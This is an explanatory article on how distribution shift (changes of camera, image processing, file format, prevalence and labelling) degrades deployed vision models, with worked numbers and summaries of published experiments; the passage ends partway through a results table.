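# Distribution shift in deployed vision models: how changes of camera, file format, document template and region degrade performance without an attacker

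## What is distribution shift, and how does it differ from an attack?

A breast-screening clinic updates the software on its X-ray machines, and the AI model that reads the images starts flagging far more women for follow-up. The model has not changed, and the number of cancers appears to be the same as the week before.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It affects all of machine learning, but in vision models the causes are often very ordinary: a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, a phone maker changes how its camera sharpens faces, a supplier redesigns its invoice, or a company sells a product in one country after building it on photographs from another. The new images may look normal to a person, but the model's error rate can still change without anyone intending it.

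### What a test score covers

Many of these models are classifiers, which take an image, $x$, and return a label, $y$, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". To build one, developers collect images whose labels they already know and split them into three sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes this routine. The training set determines the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an image into a label. The validation set lets the developers watch for overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Developers hold back the test set until training is over, then report the model's score on it.

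That figure has a known weakness even when nothing shifts. Developers go through many rounds of improvement on the same data, and Castro and colleagues point out that information about the test set leaks into their choices, which makes the score unrealistic over time. The larger limitation is that the test images usually come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training images.

Some notation makes this precise. Let $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ be the probability of meeting image $x$ together with label $y$ in the developers' data, and $p_{\text{dep}}(x,y)$ the same probability in deployment. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the model $f$ gives the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. The model then has two expected error rates:

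$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{train}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{dep}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The test score estimates $R_{\text{train}}$, but the operator cares about $R_{\text{dep}}$. A bigger test set only narrows the uncertainty about $R_{\text{train}}$, so a score computed on a million test images from one hospital can still be misleading for a hospital across town. The second hospital cannot simply measure $R_{\text{dep}}$ during use, because the images arrive without labels.

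No general theorem can connect the two error rates without further assumptions. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case. The photographs stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The model is then wrong on every image it would have classified correctly, and the change can't be detected from the images. Any claim that a model will perform well in a new setting therefore depends on an assumption about which part of the distribution stays the same.

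### Which part changes

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

The version with $p(x)$ starts with an image and then considers which label goes with it, while the version with $p(y)$ starts with a class, such as sick patients, and then considers an image from that class. Both versions are always valid. In the standard types of shift, one factor changes while another stays fixed.

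Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ with $p(y|x)$ fixed: the images change, but the correct label for a given image does not. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a page of documentation for a data-testing library, has the example of a vehicle detector that learned from clear daytime pictures and then has to work in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck. To see what this does to the error rate, write $e(x)$ for the probability that the model is wrong on image $x$. That probability depends only on $f$ and on $p(y|x)$, and neither has changed, so

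$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \int e(x)\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,dx$$

The drop in accuracy comes entirely from the change in how often each kind of image appears. The model was always bad at fog, but fog was too rare in the training and test data to affect the score much. Covariate shift can therefore also be harmless, or even helpful, if the new images are of kinds the model handles well. Castro and colleagues similarly note that when the patient population changes, a predictor that has captured $p(y|x)$ stays valid as long as the training data covered the kinds of images that occur in the new population. There is no such guarantee for variation that never appeared in training.

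Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ stays fixed, so the classes become more or less frequent but each class looks the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model flags 5% of patients. This may happen just because more patients have pneumonia in winter, even if it looks the same on an X-ray.

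Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same image. In an example from Castro and colleagues, health centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan gets a higher grade in one centre than in another. Here $e(x)$ itself changes, so a model that was right about an image can become wrong about it even though the pixels are identical. There is no clear fix without knowing how the labelling rule changed, and someone may have to relabel part of the data.

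The equations alone do not always separate these cases. Lipton and colleagues observe that the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise a lot during an epidemic. $p(y|x)$ has then changed even though the definition of pneumonia has not. This is still label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ stays fixed. Whether it is more useful to work with $p(y|x)$ or $p(x|y)$ depends on what causes what, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also explains. As a practical test, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could have changed a tumour outline that a radiologist draws by eye, because the image causes that label, so $p(y|x)$ is the natural candidate for the part that stays fixed. Editing the image could not have changed a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image,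 so $p(x|y)$ is the better candidate.

A new scanner, the most important case for vision models, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Much of the literature classifies it as covariate shift, including *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Castro and colleagues give it its own category, acquisition shift. They add a third variable, $z$, for the patient's actual anatomy, which no one observes directly, and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. A new scanner changes $p(x|z)$, the way anatomy turns into pixels, whereas a new group of patients changes $p(z)$. Strictly speaking, a change of equipment can also alter $p(y|x)$, which covariate shift assumes is fixed. Suppose new software sharpens edges, so that ordinary tissue now produces a bright speck that used to mean a calcium deposit. The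 patient's correct diagnosis is the same as before, but that pattern of pixels no longer means the same thing. Covariate shift is still a good approximation for most changes of equipment.

In practice, different types of shift can also occur together. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a model is trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and a different mix of ages. Image quality, brain size and the frequencies of the tumour types all change together. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics have found pure covariate and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a broader type that can arise when one follows the other. The pure types are still useful to know because each suggests a different repair. An operator can adjust the decision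 threshold (the score above which the system acts) if the classes have changed in frequency, but needs new labels if the labelling rule has changed.

### Label shift in numbers

Label shift can make a model much less useful without changing its sensitivity or specificity. For example, a diagnostic model might flag 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Developers measure both in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and the model is then used in general screening, where 1% do.

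| Per 10,000 people | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Do not have the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False flags (5% of these) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The model has not got any worse at telling sick from healthy. With so few sick people, though, the 5% of healthy people whom it wrongly flags swamp the correct flags. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$, the share of correct flags is

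$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The problem is not visible in overall accuracy, which rises slightly, from 94.5% to just under 95%, because the model is more accurate on healthy people and there are now more of them. A doctor who learned in the specialist clinic that two out of three flags are correct would be wrong to expect the same in screening, where only about one in seven is correct.

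The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model moves from clinic to screening. Lipton and colleagues prove that they do under pure label shift, where each class produces the same images as before. The model's answer depends on the true class only through the image, so each class also produces the same answers at the same rates. In practice, the move may break that condition. Specialist clinics could well see more advanced disease, which is easier to spot, and sensitivity would then fall in screening, in addition to the effects shown in the table. Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for cases where the same disease shows up differently in the anatomy, and they regard it as impossible to correct without strong assumptions.

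### Between sites, over time, or in the model

Covariate, label and concept shift describe what has changed. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes treat when and where it changed (over time, across environments or between groups) as largely independent of these three types.

A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere may face a distribution shift from the first day, and that shift may stay the same for years. The hospital can check for it once by testing the model on its own labelled images before relying on it. Google's mammography model needed a new threshold after a trial deployment at 12 British sites revealed a shift, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

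Drift is distribution shift that arises over time in a system already running. Checks before launch cannot find it because it has not happened yet. It can be sudden, as with a software upgrade, or too gradual to notice from one day to the next. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of traffic cameras whose image quality slowly declines as weather wears their lenses.

To the operator, both can look like a change to the model itself. Suppliers update their models too, and the first symptom may again be a jump in the number of flags. In the notation above, an update changes $f$ and a shift changes $p$. To help tell them apart, the operator can run a stored set of old images through the system again and compare the answers with the earlier ones. If the answers differ, something in the system has changed, whether the model, the threshold or the software that prepares images for the model.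 If they match, the cause is probably a change in the incoming images.

### Errors that someone wants

The mathematical definition of distribution shift does not depend on why the distribution changed. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly counts adversarial attacks as a kind of distribution shift, which is formally correct because doctored images follow a different distribution from ordinary ones. But anyone who has to respond to the errors most needs to know whether someone caused them deliberately, so it is more useful to define an attack as a case where someone chooses the input in order to produce an error. Similarly, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines an attack on a model's integrity as "deliberate interference" and excludes failures outside adversarial use.

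Ordinary drift has no attacker behind it. Somebody decided to install the X-ray software, but presumably for sharper pictures or a security fix, not for its effect on the model.

The best-known attacks on vision models use adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, often with changes too small for a person to see. Two research groups independently published an effective method for computing them in 2013, and NIST still describes defending against them as a well-known challenge.

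*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives how much larger a random change to an image must be than the smallest deliberate one to flip a model's answer. If the boundary between the model's classes is not too sharply curved, the factor is about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values that make up the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000 and the factor is near 390. An attacker who can choose freely only within a random 1% of the dimensions can still flip the answer with a change about 10 times as large as the smallest deliberate one.

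The result supports the claim that drift is not directed at a model's weakest point, but it does not establish a safety margin. Blur, sharpening or a colour cast changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way rather than at random, and the theorem does not cover such changes. They are also often far larger than an attacker would need.

Drift can also affect every input at once. After an upgrade, every image from the upgraded machines carries the change, and the resulting errors may all be in the same direction. An attacker typically has to get altered inputs into the system one at a time. One exception NIST describes is the universal perturbation, a single small pattern that causes errors in most images an attacker adds it to.

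The cause of an error is rarely visible in the image. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation. A worn lens or a careless user can produce similar defects, which is one reason drift causes false alarms in fraud checks.

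Some cases are both distribution shift and an attack. Dive into Deep Learning lists spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter among its examples of distributions that change over time. The filter's inputs do drift, but attackers cause the drift. Retraining a vision model has no effect on how its camera lens wears, whereas spammers notice which messages a retrained filter blocks and try something else.

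## Why does a new camera change a model's answers?

Two phones that photograph the same bottle from the same spot record different pixel values. In Castro and colleagues' notation, the bottle, $z$, is the same, but $p(x|z)$, the distribution of images $x$ given the bottle, has changed. Camera makers tune their products so that pictures look good to people, and most people would call the two photographs identical, but the differences can be large enough to change a model's answer.

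### From light to pixels

Light passes through the lens, which affects how sharp the image is, how much its corners darken and whether straight lines bend near the edges. The sensor behind the lens is a grid of cells that collect photons. Photons arrive at random, so a cell that receives $N$ of them on average has a typical random error of $\sqrt{N}$. That is 10% of the signal for 100 photons but only 1% for 10,000, which is why pictures from a small sensor or a dim room look grainy. Each cell also has a maximum amount of light it can record, and any light beyond that produces the same value, so the clouds in an overexposed sky turn into a flat white area.

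Exposure control determines how much light the sensor collects and how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes its three settings. A slower shutter speed brightens the image but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (the opening in the lens) also brightens it but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. A higher ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, brightens it but makes noise more visible. Auto exposure picks the combination, and manufacturers design it for human viewers.

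The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw sensor readings into a viewable picture. In most cameras each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring cells, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. Different algorithms give the most different results at edges and in fine patterns, where a bad estimate leaves coloured fringes. White balance multiplies the colour channels by different amounts so that white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp, and a different estimate of the lamp's colour tints the whole image. Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels, which removes grain but also skin pores and fabric weave. Sharpening exaggerates the edges that remain. Finally, a tone curve brightens the darker parts of the picture relative to the highlights.

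Some of these changes are easy to undo. A model's operator can reverse a colour tint by rescaling the channels, but can't recover the detail in clouds that the sensor recorded as pure white. The same limit applies to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Allegory of the Cave* (2026) points out that they work from images processed by an image signal processor (ISP), which have already lost part of the visual information.

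Developers often don't know how the images their model receives will be processed. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, note that many phone makers buy ISP chips from other companies, and that phones of the same model reportedly contain different ones. The processing can also change after purchase. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a paper on measuring water cloudiness with phone cameras, lists software updates among the possible differences between devices and concludes that validation on one phone does not establish performance on another.

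### A tone curve in numbers

The tone curve is the easiest step to work through. A sensor's response is roughly linear, so twice the light gives twice the reading. A simple tone curve raises that reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power:

$$v = x^{1/\gamma}$$

Suppose a grey wall has a linear intensity of 0.20. One camera uses $\gamma = 2.2$ and stores the wall as $0.20^{1/2.2} \approx 0.48$. Another uses $\gamma = 1.8$ and stores it as $0.20^{1/1.8} \approx 0.41$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the wall is about 18 grey levels darker in the second camera's image.

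Before an image enters a network, software commonly subtracts the average pixel value of the training images and divides by their standard deviation. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the standard deviation is about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. If a new camera changes the recorded brightness of the same wall under the same lighting by 0.07, the network's input shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations.

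| Linear intensity | Grey level, $\gamma = 2.2$ | Grey level, $\gamma = 1.8$ | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65.3 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 122.7 | 104.3 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 186.1 | 173.5 | 12.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 230.4 | 225.3 | 5.1 | 0.09 |

The offset is much smaller in bright areas than in dark ones, so the second camera changes contrast as well as brightness. An edge between regions at 0.20 and 0.80 spans about 108 grey levels in the first picture and 121 in the second.

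### From an offset to a different answer

The first layer of a typical convolutional network takes a small patch of pixels $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a constant:

$$a = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

If every pixel in the patch rises by $\delta$, the sum rises by $\delta \sum_i w_i$. A filter that responds to edges tends to have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. These roughly cancel, so a uniform change in brightness has little effect on it. The weights of filters that respond to brightness or colour don't cancel in this way, so the change does affect them. A tone curve affects even the edge filter, because it makes the edge in the example 12% stronger.

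Later layers combine thousands of these outputs. The $\max$ replaces negative values with zero, so a small change can switch a feature on or off. Many networks also rescale their internal values using averages stored during training, and those averages don't fit the new camera's images. Some of the resulting changes cancel out and some add up.

The network ends with one score per class. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. For a small change $\Delta x$ in the image, the gap changes by approximately

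$$\Delta m \approx \nabla m(x) \cdot \Delta x$$

and the answer flips if the gap shrinks by more than $m(x)$. With two classes, probabilities of 52% and 48% correspond to a gap of $\ln(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$, while 95% and 5% correspond to 2.94. A camera change that lowers the gap by 0.1 reverses the first answer and barely affects the second.

A model's low confidence in the original image predicts only some of the failures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers on photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. Among images that a model classified correctly in the original file, the least confident 20% contained 58% of the failures on screen photographs and 36% on prints under mild camera settings. Both figures are well above the 20% expected by chance, but many failures were still among images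 in which the model had been more confident. Ranking the images by how they fared under simulated blur, noise and similar damage raised the figures to 67% and 45%. An image's sensitivity to the change, $\nabla m$, therefore probably matters as well as its starting gap.

A network's output can also retain information about the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They masked 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and exceeded 30% for some of them. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would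 give 11%.

To test whether this hurts performance, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Encoders had to match each photograph to its partner from the other type of camera. They did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same camera type as the query, because the shared camera made the wrong pictures look more similar to the query. A nearly perfect success rate could fall below 85%. The effect was weaker in encoders trained on heavily altered images without labels or captions.

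### Five phones and one model

The best-known direct comparison of phones is a 2020 experiment by Cidon and colleagues. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 and a Motorola Moto G5 in front of a computer screen, in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen displayed 1,537 photographs of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed them from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, then classified the pictures from every phone using the same weights. The researchers checked the answers by hand and accepted overlapping labels, such as "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

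An image counted as unstable if the model was right on at least one phone's photograph of it and clearly wrong on at least one other's. Images the model got wrong on every phone did not count, even if the wrong answers differed. Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but 14 to 17% of the images were unstable.

Some of that instability occurs even with a single phone. An untouched Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, and the model labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". However, Cidon and colleagues found much less instability on a single phone than between phones. On unstable images, the model's confidence was usually low and about the same for right and wrong answers, as one would expect near a decision boundary. But on a noticeable group of images, the model was very confident with one phone and unsure with another.

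The researchers then tried to isolate the causes. To test compression, they used the same software to save raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung at three JPEG quality levels. Accuracy was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, highest at the heaviest compression, yet 7.6% of the images were unstable. When they saved the raw photographs as JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF, accuracy ranged from 53.9% to 55.2%, and 9.66% of the images were unstable.

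The phones' ISP chips could not be swapped, so two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, stood in for them by converting the same raw photographs. The model scored 54.75% on the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% on the Photoshop versions, with 14.11% instability. This is good evidence that the conversion from raw data matters a lot. It is weaker evidence of how much of the phones' disagreement comes from their ISPs, because the phones' conversions may differ by more or less than those of the two programs. The compression and ISP figures cannot be added together, because the model's answers may change on the same fragile images in both tests.

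Processors made almost no difference. The researchers ran the same network on identical image files on five other phones, with chips from several manufacturers, and only 0.64% of the images were unstable. This instability came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and it disappeared with PNG files.

### How stable accuracy can hide changed answers

A 15% rate of disagreement fits easily with nearly equal accuracy, because errors on different images offset each other. Wei and colleagues write this as an identity. Suppose that, after a change of camera, a share $h$ of images go from right to wrong and a share $r$ go from wrong to right. Then

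$$\text{drop in accuracy} = h - r$$

while the share of images on which exactly one of the two cameras gives a correct answer is $h + r$. If 80 images in 1,000 get worse and 70 get better, accuracy falls by one percentage point although 150 images have changed sides.

The same arithmetic shows that a model can have similar accuracy on two phones' photographs and still get many different images right. If it is right on 60% of one phone's photographs and 61% of the other's, the share of images it gets right on only one phone could be anywhere from 1% to 79%. If the ISP test's accuracy and instability figures cover the same photographs, the arithmetic suggests that switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop changed about 9.5% of the answers from right to wrong and about 4.7% from wrong to right.

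Offsetting errors matter little to someone who only needs a total, such as the number of bottles on a shelf, but they matter a lot to a user whose photographs the model starts getting wrong after a phone upgrade. New correct answers on other people's photographs don't help that user. Some harmful changes don't appear in $h$ at all. Wei and colleagues describe a case where the answer stays correct but the model's confidence drops below the decision threshold, so the system rejects an input it used to accept, with no change in accuracy. To catch either problem, a tester has to run the same scenes through both cameras and compare each pair of answers.

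### Training the disagreement away

Cidon and colleagues also tried to make the model more consistent. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Samsung photographs with a loss function that had two parts:

$$L = L_0 + \alpha L_s$$

$L_0$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and $L_s$, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises the model for treating two versions of an image differently. In the best variant, the two versions were Samsung and iPhone photographs of the same picture, and $L_s$ was the distance between the network's internal representations of them. This reduced instability between the two phones to 3.91%. Instability was 4.22% with only ten iPhone photographs per class, and 4.52% with artificial changes in colour, brightness and compression, which require no new photographs.

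The abstract reports a 75% reduction in instability, which is consistent with comparing 3.91% to the original 14 to 17%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the original range covers five phones and the new figure covers two, and adding phones can only create more chances for disagreement. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs, without the second penalty, reduced instability to 7.22%. The special loss function lowered that figure by about a further 46%.

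Converting raw images from both phones in the same way helped less, with an average improvement of 11.5%, possibly because the phones had already processed their "raw" files to some extent. Counting an answer as correct if it appeared among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%, but this doesn't help a system that must act on one answer.

The experiment is six years old and used one small network, five classes and photographs of a screen, so its exact percentages should not be applied to current models. Comparing answers image by image is still useful, because with any classifier, new errors can offset corrected ones and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

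### What happens when only the settings change

Phones differ from one another in many ways, but Baek and colleagues used a single camera and varied its settings to build their 2024 dataset, ImageNet-ES. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lights on and off. For the test half, they photographed each picture under 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five shots on auto exposure.

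| Model | Original images | Auto exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

For the first three models, auto exposure did worse than the manual settings did on average, even though some of those settings produced barely recognisable pictures. The choice of setting also mattered about as much as the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0 at the best setting scored higher than OpenCLIP-h on auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. The last column shows the best result possible, which a camera might not reach by itself, because the researchers picked the best setting afterwards using the correct labels.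 Some of the photographs that worked best for the model were too pale for a person to make out easily.

The right camera setting depends on the light, so no fixed setting solves the problem. Switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points under auto exposure, and by as much as 18.2 points under one manual setting.

Baek and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores each input by how unlike the training data it is and which an operator might use to flag bad photographs from a new camera. The scores clearly separated the original ImageNet pictures from pictures of unrelated textures, but the new photographs of the ImageNet pictures spread across the whole range, from typical to very unusual. ViM, a leading method at the time, gave overlapping scores to photographs that the model got right and wrong, and it accepted many misclassified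 ones as normal. An older method that simply uses the model's confidence separated them better, probably because the newer methods were designed to catch unfamiliar kinds of object, whereas a bad exposure changes only the low-level appearance of the same object.

Photographs of a bright screen in a dark room are not typical of everyday use. The follow-up study, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), therefore used printed images under six lighting conditions. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 new photographs. The study also tested four detection methods on three networks using the earlier screen photographs, and found that the out-of-distribution (OOD) scores for right and wrong answers overlapped.

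Vision-language models also lost much of their accuracy in more recent tests. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of CLIP scored 87.6% on the original images but, under auto exposure, only 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on the printed images. Adding artificial changes of hue, saturation and brightness during testing did not help, which suggests that the photographs had lost information that software could not restore. Photographing each scene under several settings and combining the model's answers raised the scores to 87.9% and 67.3% respectively, but this takes extra time and suits scenes that don't move.

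The size of these drops depends partly on how researchers make the photographs. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy with auto-exposure ranged from 53.9% to 87.6% when only print size and zoom changed. These tests also mostly used classifiers and encoders that researchers can run themselves, and it is unclear how far the figures apply to the large commercial multimodal models of 2026.

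### A flat picture and a cheap repair

Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*, describes a severe but mostly reversible loss of accuracy. A tiny network on a chip next to a low-cost camera detects zebra crossings. The network had learned from photographs that use the full range of grey levels, but the camera's pictures use only a narrow band in the middle. When Mali reduced the contrast of 524 dashcam frames to match the camera, accuracy fell to 47.7%. Always answering "crossing" would have scored 55.7%, since 292 of the frames contain one.

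The repair adds a contrast stage between the camera and the network. It finds the 25th darkest and 25th brightest of the image's 4,800 pixels and stretches the values between them to fill the available range. Skipping the extremes keeps one bright lamp from distorting the result, and a limit on the stretching keeps faint texture on a plain road from turning into stripes. Accuracy on the low-contrast frames rose to 78.2%, close to the 79.4% the network achieved on the frames before Mali degraded them. On 115 street photographs, accuracy fell to 67.0% and recovered to 78.3% with the contrast stage.

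Stretching worked because low contrast squeezes the grey levels together but mostly keeps them in order, so the stripes were still in the data. Across nine simulated camera effects, including blur and noise, the average gain was smaller, from 70.7% to 76.9%.

The result comes from a single independent researcher, Mali, who made the low-contrast frames in software and tested the camera live only informally. The network is also unusually weak. It scored 79.1% on the street photographs at full contrast, while a larger network, ResNet-18, scored 95.7%, so the 30-point loss can't be used to estimate the loss for bigger models. On this device, though, a simple adjustment to the image recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without retraining.

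## What happens when the file format or the image-processing software changes?

After a camera saves an image file, other software converts it into the numbers a model receives. Developers usually train a model with one set of image libraries, but the finished product may use another because it runs on a different chip or someone has upgraded a package. The model's input then changes slightly, even though the file and the model's weights are the same.

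### From a file to a model's input

A JPEG file does not contain a list of pixels. The software that writes it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. To decode a block, a program adds the patterns back together, a calculation known as the inverse discrete cosine transform. If $A_{uv}$ is the strength of each pattern, the value in row $r$ and column $s$ of the block, both counted from 0, is

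$$p_{rs} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{u=0}^{7}\sum_{v=0}^{7} w_u w_v A_{uv}\cos\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2s+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $w_0 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and every other $w$ is 1. All decoders aim at this result, but the exact calculation is slow, so some libraries use a faster version with fewer multiplications and slightly different rounding. Pixels have to be whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a tiny error can turn a 127 into a 128.

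The software then converts the colours, because JPEG files and most video formats usually store brightness (Y) separately from two colour values (U and V), while most networks learn from red, green and blue (RGB). Rounding makes the conversion slightly lossy. Under a standard set of formulas, pure red, or (255, 0, 0), becomes Y = 81, U = 90 and V = 240, and comes back as (254, 0, 0). Formats such as NV12 lose more because they keep only one pair of colour values for every four pixels, which reduces storage from 24 bits per pixel to 12. If one of the four pixels is pure red and the others are white, averaging their colours turns the red pixel dull brown, roughly (120, 57, 56). Some decoders copy the shared colour to all four pixels and others blend it with the colours of neighbouring blocks, so the same file can produce different pixels.

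Most classifiers also need a fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. A common method shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 square, which covers 77% of a square picture's area. A program that instead shrinks the whole picture to 224 pixels makes every object 12.5% smaller than in the model's usual input.

Vision-language models each prepare images in their own way. As *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes, LLaVA-1.5 pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 pixels and can also split a picture into several parts that it encodes separately. Anyone who runs such a model in different software has to reproduce this preparation as well as load the weights.

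Finally, the precision of the arithmetic may change. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers, but many chips are faster with 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 levels, so if a layer's values range from 0 to 6, the levels are about 0.024 apart and each value is rounded to the nearest one.

### Shrinking a row of pixels by hand

Of these steps, resizing leaves the most room for choice. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses a thin dark line on light paper:

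200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200

To shrink the row to two pixels, a program must replace each block of four with one value. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block, here the third. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the old pixels on either side of the new pixel's centre. That centre lies halfway between the second and third pixels, so the result is $(200+20)/2 = 110$. Area averaging uses all four pixels and gives 155.

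| Method | First new pixel, line in third place | First new pixel, line in fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 20 | 200 |
| Bilinear, no smoothing | 110 | 200 |
| Average of all four | 155 | 155 |

The second new pixel is 200 in every case. When the line moves one place to the right, the first two methods lose it, because neither uses the fourth pixel. Averaging the whole block, a form of smoothing (anti-aliasing), keeps the line but makes it fainter. The gap between 155 and 200 is about 0.8 of an ImageNet standard deviation, which is more than twice the largest offset in the earlier tone-curve example. However, it affects only pixels along the line.

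Even methods with the same name can differ. When the widely used library OpenCV shrinks a picture with bilinear interpolation, it reads only the adjacent pixels, as in the example. Another library, Pillow, averages over a wider area the more the picture shrinks. Both follow a reasonable definition of "bilinear", so neither behavior is a bug.

### How much accuracy these differences cost

In *SysNoise* (2023), researchers at SenseTime, Yale University and Beihang University trained each model with one fixed setup, then changed parts of the software during testing. They tested 26 image classifiers, five object detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel. They used four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and NVIDIA's DALI) and eleven resize methods, six from Pillow and five from OpenCV. To vary the colour processing, they converted RGB images to YUV and back.

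They also changed details inside and after the network. They varied the pooling layers, which shrink the network's internal image by sliding a window across it. If the last window doesn't fit, some software drops it and some keeps it. In the first pooling layer of a standard ResNet-50, keeping it makes the output 57 values wide instead of 56. They also varied upsampling, where a network enlarges an internal image. For detectors, they varied whether the software adds 1 when calculating the size of a box around an object.

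The table shows how many points one model of each kind lost. The detector's score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

| What changed | Classification (ResNet-50) | Detection (Faster R-CNN) | Segmentation (DeepLabV3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 76.39 | 37.36 | 78.05 |
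| Decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
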